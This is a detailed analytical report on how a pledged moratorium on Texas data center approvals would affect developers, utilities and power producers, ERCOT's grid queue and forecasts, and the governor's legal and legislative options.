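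Innio is a more surprising name on the list because it makes engines that generate power on site, which developers might buy more of when they cannot connect to the grid. Morgan Stanley expected its bookings to slow, which makes sense if a Texas halt also covers air permits, as Abbott's September order did and as Hinojosa's promise to stop "any new permits" implies.

Gioino noted that a slowdown in Texas permits would hurt neoclouds such as CoreWeave before it hurt the hyperscalers, their biggest customers. A neocloud usually borrows to build and earns little until the chips are running, while Amazon or Google also has income from retail or advertising. A slowdown might even help hyperscalers by easing the strain on their cash and raising the value of capacity they already own or lease. Baird thought neocloud share prices already reflected much of the risk, "though clearly not all."

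### What developers could lose at each stage

Galaxy has Texas projects at several stages, so the pledge would affect them differently. In July, it finished the first phase of Helios, a former bitcoin mining site in West Texas. The phase draws about 200 MW, of which 133 MW reaches the computers, and CoreWeave has leased it for 15 years, according to Galaxy Digital's *Galaxy Completes Phase I Of Its Helios Data Center Campus*. The rest of the power goes to cooling and other equipment. Halting approvals would not interrupt the rent from this phase because it is already operating. The Legislature is a greater risk to Galaxy and CoreWeave there, since it could end the sales tax exemption on replacement chips.

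The most money is at risk at sites under construction. SpaceX's Starbase project would cost $24 billion and have a 750 MW power plant, or about $32 million per megawatt if the plant matches the size of the data center. At that price, the 500 MW ranch project in north Texas would cost $16 billion. If its developer had spent half of that, all borrowed at 8 percent, a six-month wait for one missing permit would cost $320 million in interest alone. The same developer would lose nothing from a stop on new approvals if it already had every permit and a signed connection agreement. Galaxy said in July that the second phase of Helios was on schedule, but that was before both Abbott's freeze and Hinojosa's promise to impose a moratorium herself.

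The risk is less obvious for a campus that is connected but still expanding. Developers often build roads, substations and water pipes large enough for several phases, and the first building may not earn enough to pay for them. They may also have promised a tenant more capacity by a certain date, and if they miss it they could owe penalties or lose the tenant, depending on the lease, even though the original data center is running normally.

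Galaxy Digital said in September that ERCOT had conditionally classified five of the company's Texas projects for Batch Zero (*Galaxy Provides Update on ERCOT Batch Zero Large Load Classifications*, 2026). Developers with projects waiting in the queue have usually paid for land, engineering studies and grid deposits, but not yet for buildings or chips. A developer that expects a long wait can withdraw and ask for its deposit back, but loses its place in line. Many will probably wait at least until the Legislature has met.

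Developers who have only land have the least money at risk, though some could lose all of it. A ranch bought at a data center price may fall in value to what a rancher would pay. Some developers avoid this risk by buying an option, the right to purchase the land later at an agreed price. If the developer decides not to buy, the landowner keeps the option fee but loses the sale.

### The grid deposits

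Kearney and Crooks reported that Abbott's change of course raised doubts about whether data centers would get back the hundreds of millions of dollars they had paid in grid deposits. Those doubts began with his August order, and Hinojosa's win may prolong them.

The deposits are small relative to the queue. If they total $500 million and the queue holds 400 GW, the average is $1,250 per megawatt, or $625,000 for the ranch project. Serious projects have almost certainly paid more than the average. But even if all the money came from the 49.8 GW that BloombergNEF thought the audit could delay, the ranch's share would be about $5 million of the project's $16 billion total cost. Losing that much would hardly affect Google, but it could ruin a small developer that hoped to sell its site to a company like Google.

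Whether a developer gets a refund probably depends on its contract and on what the utility has done with the money. A utility can easily return cash it still holds. It can't recover what it spent on engineering studies, but it may be able to use a transformer it bought to serve another customer. If it refunded money it had already spent, it would have to recover the cost, most likely from its other customers. Senate Bill 6 requires large customers to put up security to prevent that. Developers can fairly reply that the law was meant to protect the public from companies that back out of projects by choice, and that a change in state policy is what disrupted theirs.

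### Delays that have happened and threats that have not

Abbott's freeze has already postponed the Batch Zero study, delaying every project in the group, including any of Galaxy's five that stay in it. ERCOT kept classifying projects during the postponement. TCEQ suspended stormwater permits in October and resumed normal reviews about four weeks later. A delay of that length is annoying for a developer but seldom ends a project that takes years.

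Cancellations are much harder to find. Kearney and Crooks wrote that Abbott's freeze had put tens of billions of dollars of projects in jeopardy, but they did not name an abandoned project. Bickerton's account of Musk's plans does not report a cancellation either. McCormick described companies asking a question, not deciding to leave, and Ives's figure of 80 to 100 lost sites is a forecast for the whole country.

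It is also hard to tell whether the freeze pushed any developers toward on-site power. Developers were already choosing it because the grid could not serve them soon enough, and Abbott's September order then removed much of the incentive to switch. An air permit issued after mid-November for a project that had been waiting on ERCOT would be better evidence.

Companies may also have dropped sites they never announced. They often keep early plans secret, and a developer that lets a land option expire does not have to tell anyone. News reports could therefore undercount cancellations, mostly of projects on which developers had spent little.

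### The case against a halt

Developers usually defend data centers by citing jobs and tax revenue. They have a better argument against a moratorium, which is that it would hurt companies already building more than it would hurt speculators. A speculator with an option on a ranch can wait at almost no cost, while a developer that has borrowed billions for a half-finished campus pays interest every day. ERCOT's audit is meant to distinguish between the two, but Hinojosa made no such distinction when she worded her pledge in October.

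The lack of an end date makes this worse. A lender can allow for a six-month delay or the cost of a strict water rule, but financing a campus is much harder when nobody knows which laws would satisfy the governor or when the Legislature might pass them. Some companies would build outside Texas, where their data centers would use just as much power and water, and Texas would lose the property taxes.

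Supporters of a halt can answer that much of this uncertainty would exist without one. Abbott and Hinojosa both promised new laws in 2027 and an end to the state's sales tax exemptions, so no lender could have counted on the old rules. Continuing approvals during the debate would also encourage the rush that Hinojosa warned about in July. Residents would then live for decades with data centers that the new rules might have improved or kept out.

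The threat to leave Texas is also weaker than it was a year ago. Voters in ten states decided 41 data center measures in November, and most of them favored restrictions or bans, Bickerton reported. A company that gives up on Texas may face similar opposition in Ohio or Georgia, without Texas's cheap land. Some investors would welcome a slower buildout. After the vote, some analysts argued that political resistance could deflate an AI bubble without bursting it, according to Gioino.

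The answer is convincing for projects that are still mostly plans. It is much less convincing for a half-built campus that needs one more permit, because the neighbors already have the data center and the developer has already spent the money. Hinojosa could address most of that objection by exempting such sites, but her October pledge covers "all data center approvals."

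## How utilities and power producers responded

Vistra and Sempra, Oncor's parent company, both supported Abbott's August freeze on grid connections, although they expect years of business from data centers. After Hinojosa won, Sempra announced a larger spending plan for Oncor, and Vistra's chief executive said the elections had made the future of data centers clearer. Both companies had reasons to reassure investors, but a halt would also affect them less directly than it would a developer with a half-built campus.

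### How each kind of company earns money

A wires utility such as Oncor earns a return on the money it has invested in power lines and substations, at a rate the PUC sets. If it spends $100 million on a new line, shareholders supply 40 percent, and the PUC allows them a 10 percent annual return on their share, they would earn about $4 million in the first year and gradually less as the line ages. Oncor does not sell the electricity, so its profit grows mainly when it builds more. Sempra told investors in February that it aimed to grow its regulated assets by 11 percent a year, with about 95 percent of its earnings coming from regulated businesses.

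A stop on approvals therefore threatens a utility's growth more than its current income, because the utility keeps earning money on lines already in service. Even if Oncor had built a line for a data center that never arrived, the PUC would probably let it recover the costs from other customers, as long as the spending was reasonable at the time.

A power producer such as Vistra sells electricity at market prices. A 1,000 MW plant that runs 8,000 hours a year generates 8 million megawatt-hours, so a price increase of $5 per megawatt-hour brings in another $40 million a year without new construction. Vistra produces about a quarter of the electricity Texas needs, and about half its output goes to Texas, according to the Dallas Fed's *Texas electricity providers draw on variety of sources*. It sells much of its power in advance, so a change in market prices takes time to affect its profits.

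Speculative projects do little for a power producer because they never buy power. They also take up engineers' time and make it harder to judge how many new plants the state needs. If the audit removed them from the queue, Vistra's actual customers might connect sooner. A moratorium that also stopped those customers would be much worse for Vistra, since weaker demand would hold down the price of power from all its Texas plants.

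NRG, another large power producer, sells into the same market. Both companies could benefit if Texas adopts Abbott's proposal to require new data centers to add generation to the grid, because many developers would want an experienced partner to build and run the plants.

CenterPoint, which owns the wires around Houston, and AEP Texas, which owns them in much of south and west Texas, earn money the way Oncor does. Entergy Texas, by contrast, owns power plants as well as wires. It serves the area around Beaumont, which is outside ERCOT, so a halt to ERCOT connections would not affect its customers.

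### Support for the freeze in August

By August 7, four days after Abbott's order, Sempra's executives had backed the pause on new grid connections, citing growing public opposition and the need for "durable long-term outcomes" (Penrod, 2026, *Oncor weighs impact of Texas data center freeze*). Oncor's queue then held nearly 300 GW of requests, more than any utility could have built lines for, so Sempra could support a review of the queue without giving up much.

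Vistra's chief executive, James Burke, was blunter on an earnings call that day. "I'd like to see the queues culled, at the end of the day," he said, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. Stacey Doré, the company's chief strategy officer, also supported what she called Abbott's attempt to "thin the queue."

Vistra's most important data center deal in Texas looked safe at the time. It had agreed to sell Amazon 1.2 GW, half the capacity of its Comanche Peak nuclear plant, for 20 years. Amazon was building a $5 billion data center nearby and expected to start taking power in 2027. Burke thought "baseload" projects, the group ERCOT had already studied, would go ahead, and said nobody in Austin had signaled that they would be seriously delayed. Vistra was supporting a pause that it expected to affect mainly other companies' customers.

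Burke did lower one forecast on the August call, saying he expected ERCOT's electricity demand to grow 4% to 6% a year. In May he had considered annual growth of "at least 5% to 6%" reasonable through 2030, Utility Dive reported. He expected much of the growth to come from factories, new residents and electrification rather than data centers. Utility Dive does not connect the lower forecast to Abbott's order. Burke also described wholesale prices in 2026 as soft.

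If peak demand grew at the same rate as total use, the bottom of Vistra's new range would put the 2030 peak at about 107 GW, compared with 111 GW at 5 percent growth. The difference is about the output of four large nuclear reactors. But the top of the range did not change, so Vistra allowed for slower growth but did not necessarily predict it.

### Spending plans and guidance in November

Sempra reported its third-quarter results on November 5, two days after the election. Oncor expected its basic spending plan for 2027 to 2031 to be about 20 percent larger than its plan for 2026 to 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Sempra Adjusted Q3 Earnings Rise* (2026). The older plan, which Oncor (2026) announced in February, was $47.5 billion, so the new one would be about $57 billion. The plan before that, for 2025 to 2029, was $36 billion.

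The $9.5 billion increase is not a response to Hinojosa's victory, because a utility cannot redo a five-year plan in two days. Oncor had probably settled most of the figures before the election. Part of the increase may come from moving the plan forward a year, which replaces 2026 with 2031, when a growing utility would expect to spend more. In February, Sempra had identified another $9 billion of possible investment through 2030, most of it for Oncor, and some of that may have moved into the new plan.

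Sempra's adjusted profit rose to $917 million from $728 million a year earlier. The company expected 2026 adjusted earnings near the top of its range of $4.80 to $5.30 per share, and kept its 2027 range at $5.10 to $5.70. Its Texas business earned $460 million, up from $306 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Sempra Q3 2026* (2026). Oncor (2026) reported net income of $572 million for the quarter, more than half what it had earned in all of 2025.

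Allen Nye, Oncor's chief executive, said it was "too soon to tell exactly" how the election results would affect the company, and that both parties wanted "a strong and growing Texas" (DiGangi, 2026, *Sempra expects 20% increase to Oncor’s spending plan, driven by load growth*). Jeff Martin, who runs Sempra, told investors that Oncor was still seeing "remarkably strong demand growth."

The number of requests supports Martin's view, at least as a measure of developers' interest. The table combines figures from Sempra, Oncor and Nexithon Technologies with the second-quarter figures in Oncor (2026).

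| Date | Large-customer requests in Oncor's queue | Data center requests |
|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | More than 600 | About 210 GW |
| March 31, 2026 | 697 | About 271 GW |
| June 30, 2026 | 737 | About 282 GW |
| September 30, 2026 | 795 | 293 GW |

Data center requests grew by about 11 GW in the spring and another 11 GW in the summer, although Abbott had stopped new connections for most of the summer. Developers evidently did not expect the freeze to last, though some may have filed to keep a place in line in case it did. The figures end before Hinojosa promised to issue a moratorium herself, so they do not reflect how developers reacted to her pledge.

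On Vistra's November 6 earnings call, Burke said the midterm results in Texas and elsewhere helped to provide clarity about data center development, Howland reported, and he repeated his complaint about inflated queues. The company's net profit of $1.14 billion for the quarter included an unrealized gain on hedges that settle in future years (Vistra, 2026), so it is a poor guide to how much electricity data centers are buying.

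After the vote, utility executives across the country shifted from promoting their lists of planned data centers to stressing other sources of growth, their concern about household bills and their good relations with incoming officials, according to Lutz (2026), in *2026 Q3 earnings roundup*. Vistra's Burke had already made the point about other sources of growth in August.

### How much of Oncor's growth depends on unapproved data centers

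The 45 GW that Oncor submitted to ERCOT's first batch study is a better measure of the utility's likely growth than the whole queue. The table compares each of ERCOT's provisional groups with Oncor's record demand of 33.3 GW, set on August 24.

| Group in Batch Zero | Size | Compared with Oncor's record demand |
|---|---|---|
| Already running | 10 GW | 30 percent |
| Classed as base load but not yet running | 14 GW | 42 percent |
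| Still to be studied in the batch | 21 GW | 63 percent |

The second and third groups add up to 35 GW of possible growth, enough to double the load on Oncor's system. ERCOT still has to study 21 GW of that, or 60 percent. Data centers make up about 94 percent of the capacity in Oncor's full queue. If the share is the same in Batch Zero, data centers that still need a study account for just under 20 GW, or about 56 percent of the possible growth.

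The figure could be much higher under Hinojosa's pledge. Engineers have already studied the 14 GW of base load that isn't yet running, but some of those projects may still need an environmental permit or final approval from the grid operator. If the moratorium stopped every data center among them, it would delay about 94 percent of Oncor's possible growth. The range is wide because her pledge does not define "approval."

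Those percentages describe electricity demand, and the share of Oncor's spending at risk is probably smaller. Oncor has to maintain its existing network whatever happens to data centers. It also plans to build part of a new system of 765-kilovolt lines, which would serve current customers as well as future growth. A stop on individual connections would not cancel those lines, though there would be less reason to build all of them if many data centers were never built.

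Even so, the possible loss to shareholders is large. On the terms assumed earlier, the additional $9.5 billion would earn them about $380 million a year once Oncor had spent it all, more than a third of Oncor's 2025 net income. Investors had been counting on such growth. Sempra expected its regulated assets in Texas and California to almost double to $97 billion by 2030, according to Bloomberg's *Sempra Plans Record Spending to 2030 Amid Texas Data Center Boom* (2026).

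In April, Oncor representative Brian Lloyd told a Texas House committee that customers other than data centers in the company's queue would by themselves add about 60 percent to its peak demand. He included oil and gas companies, cryptocurrency mines and public bodies in that group (Lloyd, 2026, *House State Affairs Interim Hearing on Data Centers*). But those requests may be inflated too, since Oncor put only about a seventh of its queue into Batch Zero. If the same share of the 19 GW requested by these other customers is serious, they would add less than 3 GW, or about 8 percent, to peak demand.

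Oncor also holds about $6.0 billion in collateral from developers of power plants and large loads, including $2.0 billion for its Batch Zero projects, according to Nexithon Technologies. That is much more than the hundreds of millions of dollars in deposits that Kearney and Crooks reported for data centers across the state, probably because collateral can include bank guarantees, which don't require developers to hand over cash. The $2.0 billion comes to about $57,000 per megawatt across the 35 GW not yet running, or $29 million for the 500 MW ranch project.

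The collateral would only partly protect households. Oncor can use it when a developer cancels after the utility has begun spending, but it may not cover a long-distance line built for many customers. WBAP's *Oncor Eyes Bigger Texas Grid Buildout* (2026) presented the larger spending plan as a question of who would pay. If Oncor builds for 35 GW of demand and a moratorium leaves only 15 GW, its remaining customers could face higher charges for several years. Hinojosa could limit that risk by having the PUC review which lines Texas still needs while approvals are on hold.

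### ERCOT's demand forecast since the election

ERCOT does not appear to have revised its demand forecast between the election and early December, though officials had warned in August that Abbott's freeze could affect its next forecast. In the existing long-term forecast, peak demand reaches 154 GW by 2035, or growth of about 6 percent a year from the 2026 record, which matches the top of Vistra's range. ERCOT's steeper projection, in which demand doubles by 2032, would require growth of about 12 percent a year.

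Utilities supply much of the data for these forecasts. On April 1, Oncor gave ERCOT figures for 122 GW of large loads in its area through 2036, for use in transmission planning. That is nearly twice the growth in the long-term forecast for the entire ERCOT grid. Some of the 122 GW is already running, but ERCOT would still have to discount the rest heavily to reconcile the two figures.

The audit should help ERCOT decide how heavily to weigh these projects in its forecast. Nexithon Technologies reported that the survey answers cover about 177 GW, or 97 percent of the capacity ERCOT asked about. Thirty-three projects of more than 1 GW each account for 36 percent of that, about 64 GW. That roughly equals all the growth in the long-term forecast, so a few dozen decisions by large companies could make the forecast much too high or too low.

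ERCOT found gaps in many of the answers and sent further questions to 80 percent of the 257 developers it reviewed. Some had not proved that they controlled their sites or that they had ordered equipment that takes years to deliver. In other cases it was unclear which companies were related or how much financial security they had posted. A developer with a signed lease and a transformer on order should be able to answer the questions easily, though missing paperwork does not prove that a project is speculative.

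The grid operator is also looking at smaller customers. On October 26 it sent utilities 132 requests for information about loads of 10 to 75 MW, with answers due three days after the election. It was concerned that these customers could take up grid capacity already set aside for base load. Developers have a reason to stay just below 75 MW, the threshold for the special rules in Senate Bill 6. The PUC is discussing a standard contract for large customers that would set what each developer must pay and when, which could make future forecasts more reliable.

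### How power company shares moved

Vistra's shares rose despite Abbott's freeze. *Beyond Meta and Nuclear* (South, 2026) reported that they gained 8.4 percent in the week before September 10 and pointed to the company's long contracts with Meta and Amazon and its purchases of gas plants. Abbott had not yet stopped environmental permits at that point.

Investors treated Vistra and Sempra very differently after the election. Vistra fell 14 percent on November 4, while the Dow rose 3 percent. Sempra fell about 4.1 percent the next day, from $82.59 at the open to $79.20 in late afternoon, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Sempra Drops 4.1% on Q3 2026 Earnings Filing Day* (2026). The S&P 500 lost 4.4 percent that day, so Sempra roughly matched the market.

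That pattern fits how the two companies earn money. A lower demand forecast can reduce the value of every power plant Vistra owns in Texas, while Sempra keeps its return on existing lines. But the comparison is rough, because Vistra also owns plants in other states where voters had turned against data centers, and Sempra has a large California business with its own regulatory problems. A fall of more than 4 percent was also unusually sharp for a regulated utility, particularly one that had just reported better profits than analysts expected.

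### Reasons to doubt the executives' calm

Burke's statement to investors about inflated queues is believable, even though he made it two days after Vistra had lost about a seventh of its market value, when he had every reason to reassure them. He was already making the argument before Hinojosa won. Three months before the election, he had asked for the queues to be culled, and in May he had told investors that Vistra's growth forecasts were below many official ones.

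His remark about clarity is harder to accept. The election settled who would govern Texas, but Hinojosa has not explained which approvals she would stop or which laws would end the moratorium. Vistra would benefit from knowing that speculators will leave the queue, but not if Amazon's later buildings also had to wait. Vistra expects its new customers to connect in 2027 and 2028, so a halt of a few months might cost it little, but one lasting into 2028 would overlap with most of the growth it has described to investors.

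Nye's comments are less informative, because almost nothing that happens in 2027 could prove them wrong. Sempra's decision to keep its 2027 earnings range is stronger evidence, since the company would have to explain a cut to shareholders. But most of its 2027 profit will come from its California utilities and from lines that Oncor has built or is building, so Sempra could keep that range and still expect a moratorium to reduce its growth later in the decade.

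Sempra plans to present its final spending plan for 2027 to 2031 in February, about a month after Hinojosa takes office. A total well below $57 billion, or a shift of much of the spending to 2030 and 2031, would suggest the company was more worried than it sounded in November. A large drop in the $2.0 billion of Batch Zero collateral would be an earlier warning, because it would mean serious developers were leaving along with the speculators. For Vistra, the clearest warning signs would be a growth forecast below 4 percent or a delay to the Amazon connection at Comanche Peak.

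## What Hinojosa can halt as governor and what needs the Legislature

Hinojosa can replace Abbott's instructions to state agencies on the day she takes office, and the agencies may follow hers as they followed his. But no Texas law clearly lets a governor stop data center approvals over an agency's objection, and she cannot fire the commissioners Abbott appointed. She would almost certainly need a new law to stop a site that already has its permits, or to keep a pause in force if opponents fought it hard in court. Republicans still control the state Senate, so that law would need Republican votes.

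Hinojosa has described the governor's power more broadly. At her July press conference, she said Abbott had "the sole unique authority to issue an emergency executive order" and to call a special session, according to Courier Texas' *Texas Democrats call for more data center accountability*. She was right that only the governor can call a special session, but no court has decided whether an emergency order can halt an industry's permits.

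### Directions to the PUC and TCEQ

Her simplest option is to send letters like Abbott's to the PUC, ERCOT and TCEQ, but there may be little of his freeze left to extend. TCEQ has already resumed its reviews. Mesa, citing Politico, noted that one of the first permits it issued afterward was an air permit for the gas plant at Starbase. The stop on grid connections could also end a month before Hinojosa takes office if the PUC accepts ERCOT's audit on December 17, and she would then have to start a new one.

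The Texas constitution requires the governor to see that the laws are faithfully executed, but it divides executive power among separately elected officials and appointed commissions. A Texas governor usually can't dismiss agency heads who ignore an order. Governors have that power over most agency heads in New York, where Governor Hochul signed what Jones Day called the first statewide moratorium on new large data centers. Abbott's letters probably worked because he had appointed the commissioners, rather than because the law plainly required them to obey.

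One court has ruled on a similar order. In 2005, Governor Rick Perry ordered state officials to speed up permit hearings for coal-fired power plants, and in 2007 a Travis County judge blocked the order on the ground that Perry lacked authority to issue it. A temporary ruling by one trial judge does not bind other courts, but a developer would still cite it because it also concerned a governor trying to change the pace of environmental permits.

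Hinojosa would have a stronger legal position on the grid, since state law gives the PUC broad authority over ERCOT. After Abbott's August letter, ERCOT said it would ask the PUC for a "good cause exception" to its Batch Zero deadlines, according to Morrison Foerster's *Texas Governor Orders Data Center Moratorium* (2026). With an exception, the delay would be a commission decision under its own rules, which is easier to defend in court than a governor's letter. Hinojosa could ask the PUC to use the same method.

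ERCOT's pause also affected projects much further along than those waiting for a study. ERCOT stopped approving the energizing of data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Demonstrates Expanded Risks for Data Center Developers* (2026). Energizing is the final step, when the utility switches on the power, so a developer could finish a building and be left without power. Renewing this part of the freeze would be the closest Hinojosa could come to stopping a nearly completed project without forbidding construction.

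Hinojosa might not need a formal moratorium to slow the grid process. Developers submit computer models of how their sites would behave during a grid disturbance, and WilmerHale reported that only 18 percent of those submitted had passed ERCOT's first review. Existing rules let ERCOT hold a project back until its model works. ERCOT had also said it did not expect to deliver the Batch Zero results by its April 9, 2027 deadline. Many of the largest projects may therefore spend most of the legislative session waiting, whatever Hinojosa does.

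TCEQ has less freedom to wait. Under the Texas Clean Air Act, the commission "shall grant" an air permit within a reasonable time if the plant uses the best available pollution controls and would not endanger health. Waiting a few weeks for an audit may be reasonable, but waiting five months for lawmakers to pass a bill is harder to justify, because the bill would not change whether a current application meets current standards. State law also lets applicants ask a court to make TCEQ act if it delays too long.

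Either agency could try to give a pause a firmer legal basis by adopting an emergency rule. Texas agencies can skip the usual notice and comment if they find an imminent danger to public health, safety or welfare. The rule can last up to 120 days, and the agency can renew it once for 60 more. Even if renewed, a rule adopted on January 19 would expire by July 18, after the regular session but before most new laws take effect. The commissioners would have to vote for the rule and explain the danger, and a developer could challenge their reasons.

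### An order under the Texas Disaster Act

The Texas Disaster Act of 1975 is the most likely basis for the emergency order Hinojosa described. It lets a governor declare a disaster when widespread or severe harm has occurred or is imminent, and the governor's orders under it have the force of law. The causes it lists include drought, extreme heat, air contamination and any "other public calamity requiring emergency action." Its definition of an energy emergency covers shortages of petroleum, natural gas and liquid fuels but does not list electricity, so an order based on the grid would probably have to rely on the "other public calamity" wording.

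A declaration lasts 30 days, but the governor can renew it. Abbott renewed his COVID-19 declaration for more than three years and also kept a border declaration in force for years. Hinojosa would need only five renewals to keep a declaration in force from January 19 to June 20, the last day she could sign or veto bills from the regular session. The Legislature can end a declaration by passing a law, which she could veto.

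Courts mostly let Abbott's pandemic orders stand, although some rulings did not decide how far the act goes. In 2020, the Texas Supreme Court rejected county judges' challenge to an order on bail because the judges lacked standing to sue. In *Abbott v. Harris County* (2023), it upheld his ban on local mask mandates. That case concerned whether state or local officials control disaster response, so it does not settle whether a governor can stop private companies from obtaining permits that state law entitles them to.

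Hinojosa would also have to persuade a court that there is a disaster. Texas has repeated droughts, and a severe one in a county where a data center draws river water would be a serious argument for a local order. The case for a statewide stop based on what hundreds of unbuilt sites might use in 2030 is much weaker, because harm several years away is hardly imminent. The act lets a governor suspend regulations about state procedure, but the duty to grant a qualifying air permit is not just procedural. Under the state constitution, only the Legislature can suspend laws.

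An emergency order could in theory do things the letters can't, such as stop work at sites that already have permits. The act allows a governor to control the movement of people and the occupancy of premises in a disaster area. Hinojosa has not said she would use it this way. Doing so would invite the most expensive lawsuits, and a judge would consider her broadest claim of power before any narrower one.

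### New commissioners

Martin and Baddour pointed out soon after the vote that the incoming leaders can appoint new environmental regulators, but Hinojosa can't replace them quickly. The PUC's five commissioners and TCEQ's three serve staggered six-year terms, and the next regular vacancies come at the end of August and the beginning of September 2027. By then she could normally replace one TCEQ commissioner and one or two at the PUC, not a majority of either. Public Citizen has demanded that the TCEQ commissioners resign, and she could act sooner if they did.

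Hinojosa cannot remove the remaining commissioners on her own. The constitution lets governors remove only their own appointees, and only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. She can, as Mesa noted, choose a different chair for each agency on her first day, but she must pick from the current commissioners. A chair has considerable influence over the agenda and staff but only one vote.

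Her own nominees would also need the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, or 21 votes if all 31 attend. Republicans hold at least 16 seats, so she would need at least six Republican votes even if every Democrat agreed. A nominee who promised to stop all data center permits might not get those votes. Hinojosa could also try to withdraw the nomination of any Abbott appointee the Senate has not yet confirmed and name someone else. The constitution limits which vacancies a governor who has lost reelection can fill.

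When a seat opens while the Legislature is not meeting, the governor's appointee can usually start work at once and wait for confirmation. Someone Hinojosa appointed in September 2027 might serve until the 2029 session before facing a vote, unless she called a special session first. Appointments are therefore a poor way to start a moratorium in January 2027, but her appointees could decide how strictly the agencies enforce a new law two years later.

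### Special sessions and the veto

A special session lasts up to 30 days, and lawmakers can pass laws only on subjects the governor chooses. Hinojosa will have little use for one in January because the regular session will already be under way. If that session ends on May 31 without a data center law, she could call as many special sessions as she liked, but she could not make lawmakers pass anything.

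Hinojosa could use her veto to protect a moratorium but not to create one. If lawmakers passed a bill ordering the agencies to resume approvals, she could veto it, and an override would need two-thirds of each chamber, which is very unlikely because Democrats control the House. She could also veto a bill she considered too weak. Her condition for ending the pause would then remain unmet, but she would be responsible for the delay, and a developer's lawyer could tell a judge that she had rejected the law she claimed to be waiting for.

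The table shows which of these tools could reach the projects that are hardest for a state to stop.

| Tool | Construction that already has its permits | Site with its own power plant and no grid connection | Site outside ERCOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction to the PUC and ERCOT | Cannot stop the work, but could delay grid power | No | Mostly no |
| Direction to TCEQ | No | Yes, if it still needs an air or stormwater permit | Yes, if it still needs a TCEQ permit |
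| Disaster Act order | Possibly, with high legal risk | Possibly | Possibly |
| New commissioners | No more than the agency itself can | Through TCEQ permits | Through TCEQ permits |
| Veto | No | No | No |
| New law, in a regular or special session | Yes, though owners may have a claim for compensation | Yes | Yes |

Smaller sites are another gap. WilmerHale noted that projects below 75 MW might fall outside Abbott's August order. Hinojosa's pledge covers "all data center approvals," but the PUC has no separate process for approving a 40 MW data center, so she would need it to create one.

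### Lawsuits

A developer's best claim would probably be that officials had no authority to stop processing its application. Texas courts allow suits that ask a judge to order an official to follow the law, but the state is immune from most claims for damages. A developer with a complete air permit application would have a stronger case than one waiting for a grid study, because the air law sets out what TCEQ must decide and ERCOT's timetable is more flexible.

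PUC chairman Thomas Gleeson gave challengers some help in July when he asked for more authority. Texas Policy Research's *Texas Data Center Audit Raises Executive Authority Questions* cites his request as evidence that decisions of this size belong to the Legislature. The group, which favors limited government, supports ending tax breaks but objects to governors deciding "when lawful private investment may proceed." Hinojosa could reply that Gleeson was asking for new regulatory powers, while a short delay uses powers the PUC already has, but this argument gets weaker the longer the delay lasts.

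Owners could also argue that a moratorium takes their property without compensation, but that claim is hard to win against a temporary stop. In 2002, the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, and told courts to weigh the length of the delay, the economic loss and what the owner had reasonably expected. A company that began a campus in 2024, at Abbott's invitation, would have a better case than someone who bought a ranch in October 2026, who would struggle to argue that a pause was unforeseeable.

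The Texas Private Real Property Rights Preservation Act could be a bigger threat to a moratorium. It lets owners sue over some government actions that reduce the value of their land by 25 percent or more. A ranch that loses its premium as a data center site could easily lose that much value. If the owner wins, a court can set the action aside unless the government chooses to pay. The act exempts some measures against real threats to health and safety, so the state's written reasons for a moratorium would matter a great deal.

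Many disputes would be between private companies. After the August order, Morrison Foerster asked whether lenders have to keep funding a building whose power supply is uncertain, and whether a state halt excuses a developer that misses a delivery date. Such an excuse depends on the contract's force majeure clause, which covers events outside a party's control. Companies that signed contracts after August had a chance to write a data center pause into that clause, but those with older contracts may argue over whether a governor's letter counts as a change in law.

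Approvals might not restart at once if challengers won in a trial court. An appeal by the state usually suspends the trial judge's injunction, though a higher court can decide otherwise. A moratorium that courts eventually struck down could therefore outlast the legislative session. By early December, no court or attorney general appeared to have published an opinion on Hinojosa's plan. The law firms' analyses date mostly from August and September and concern Abbott's orders. *Texas election results* (Evans, 2026) reports that a Democrat also won the race for attorney general, so the state's lawyers will probably be willing to defend her.

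### Control of the Legislature

Democrats won the Texas House for the first time in decades, Evans reported, while Republicans kept the Senate. PBS News' *Democrats win full control of more state governments and the Texas House* (2026) described the Texas result as one of a series of gains nationwide. *With Democrats in control, how will Gina Hinojosa govern?* (Guo, 2026) reported that Hinojosa was careful not to overpromise during the campaign because she expected Republican majorities. Guo's statement that Hinojosa and her Democratic allies would now control the government is true of the executive offices and the House, but no data center bill can become law without the Senate.

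The lieutenant governor presides over the Senate and traditionally appoints its committees and decides which bills come up for a vote. Vikki Goodwin, the Democrat who won that office, joined the calls for data center moratoriums during the campaign, Courier Texas reported. But most of the office's power comes from rules the senators adopt themselves, and Serrano (2026) reported in *GOP state senators may try to rein in Texas lieutenant governor's power* that the Republican majority could significantly weaken it. Republicans may be able to do so before Goodwin takes office, because the Senate usually adopts its rules in the first days of a session and her term starts a week after the next one opens.

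Recent Senate rules have also required five-ninths of the members present to bring most bills to the floor, or 18 votes in a full chamber. If that rule stays, Democrats would need at least three Republicans to get a vote on any of Hinojosa's proposals. If Republicans abolish it, they could pass their own bills in the Senate by a simple majority without Democratic votes, but the House would still have to pass them.

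### Bills filed since the election

The first important data center bill came from Joan Huffman, the Republican who chairs the Senate Finance Committee. Her Senate Bill 293 would repeal the tax breaks, and 23 senators had signed on, according to *Democrats Are Filing Bills Like A Majority Party* (Davis, 2026). At least eight of them must be Republicans. KXXV's *Senator Joan Huffman files legislation that would repeal tax exemptions* (2026) quotes her calling the growing revenue loss "unsustainable." She had voted for the exemption, as most legislators did, but told a July hearing that "it's a much different animal these days," according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas lawmakers reconsider tax incentives for data centers*.

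Lawmakers filed 1,262 bills that first day, Davis reported, and they can keep filing until March 12, the 60th day of the session. Most newly elected members cannot file until they are sworn in. The early list is therefore a poor guide to what the new House majority wants to do about data centers, and bills based on Hinojosa's six proposals may not appear until January or later.

Hinojosa needs this bill because she can't end the exemption herself. Its terms are in the tax code, as shown by the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2888*, a 2025 bill to amend them. Comptroller-elect Sarah Eckhardt is a fellow Democrat but has to apply the law as written. SB 293 could also be challenged for starting in the Senate, because the constitution requires bills that raise revenue to start in the House, and ending a tax exemption arguably raises revenue. A matching House bill would avoid this problem.

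In July, Holland & Knight (2026) warned clients that the exemption was "at real risk" and that new rules on the grid, water and local impacts were possible. The exemption's cost to the state budget gives the two parties a good reason to agree. The Texas Tribune (2026) said the official estimate of $3.2 billion over two years was probably far too low because developers were building so many new sites.

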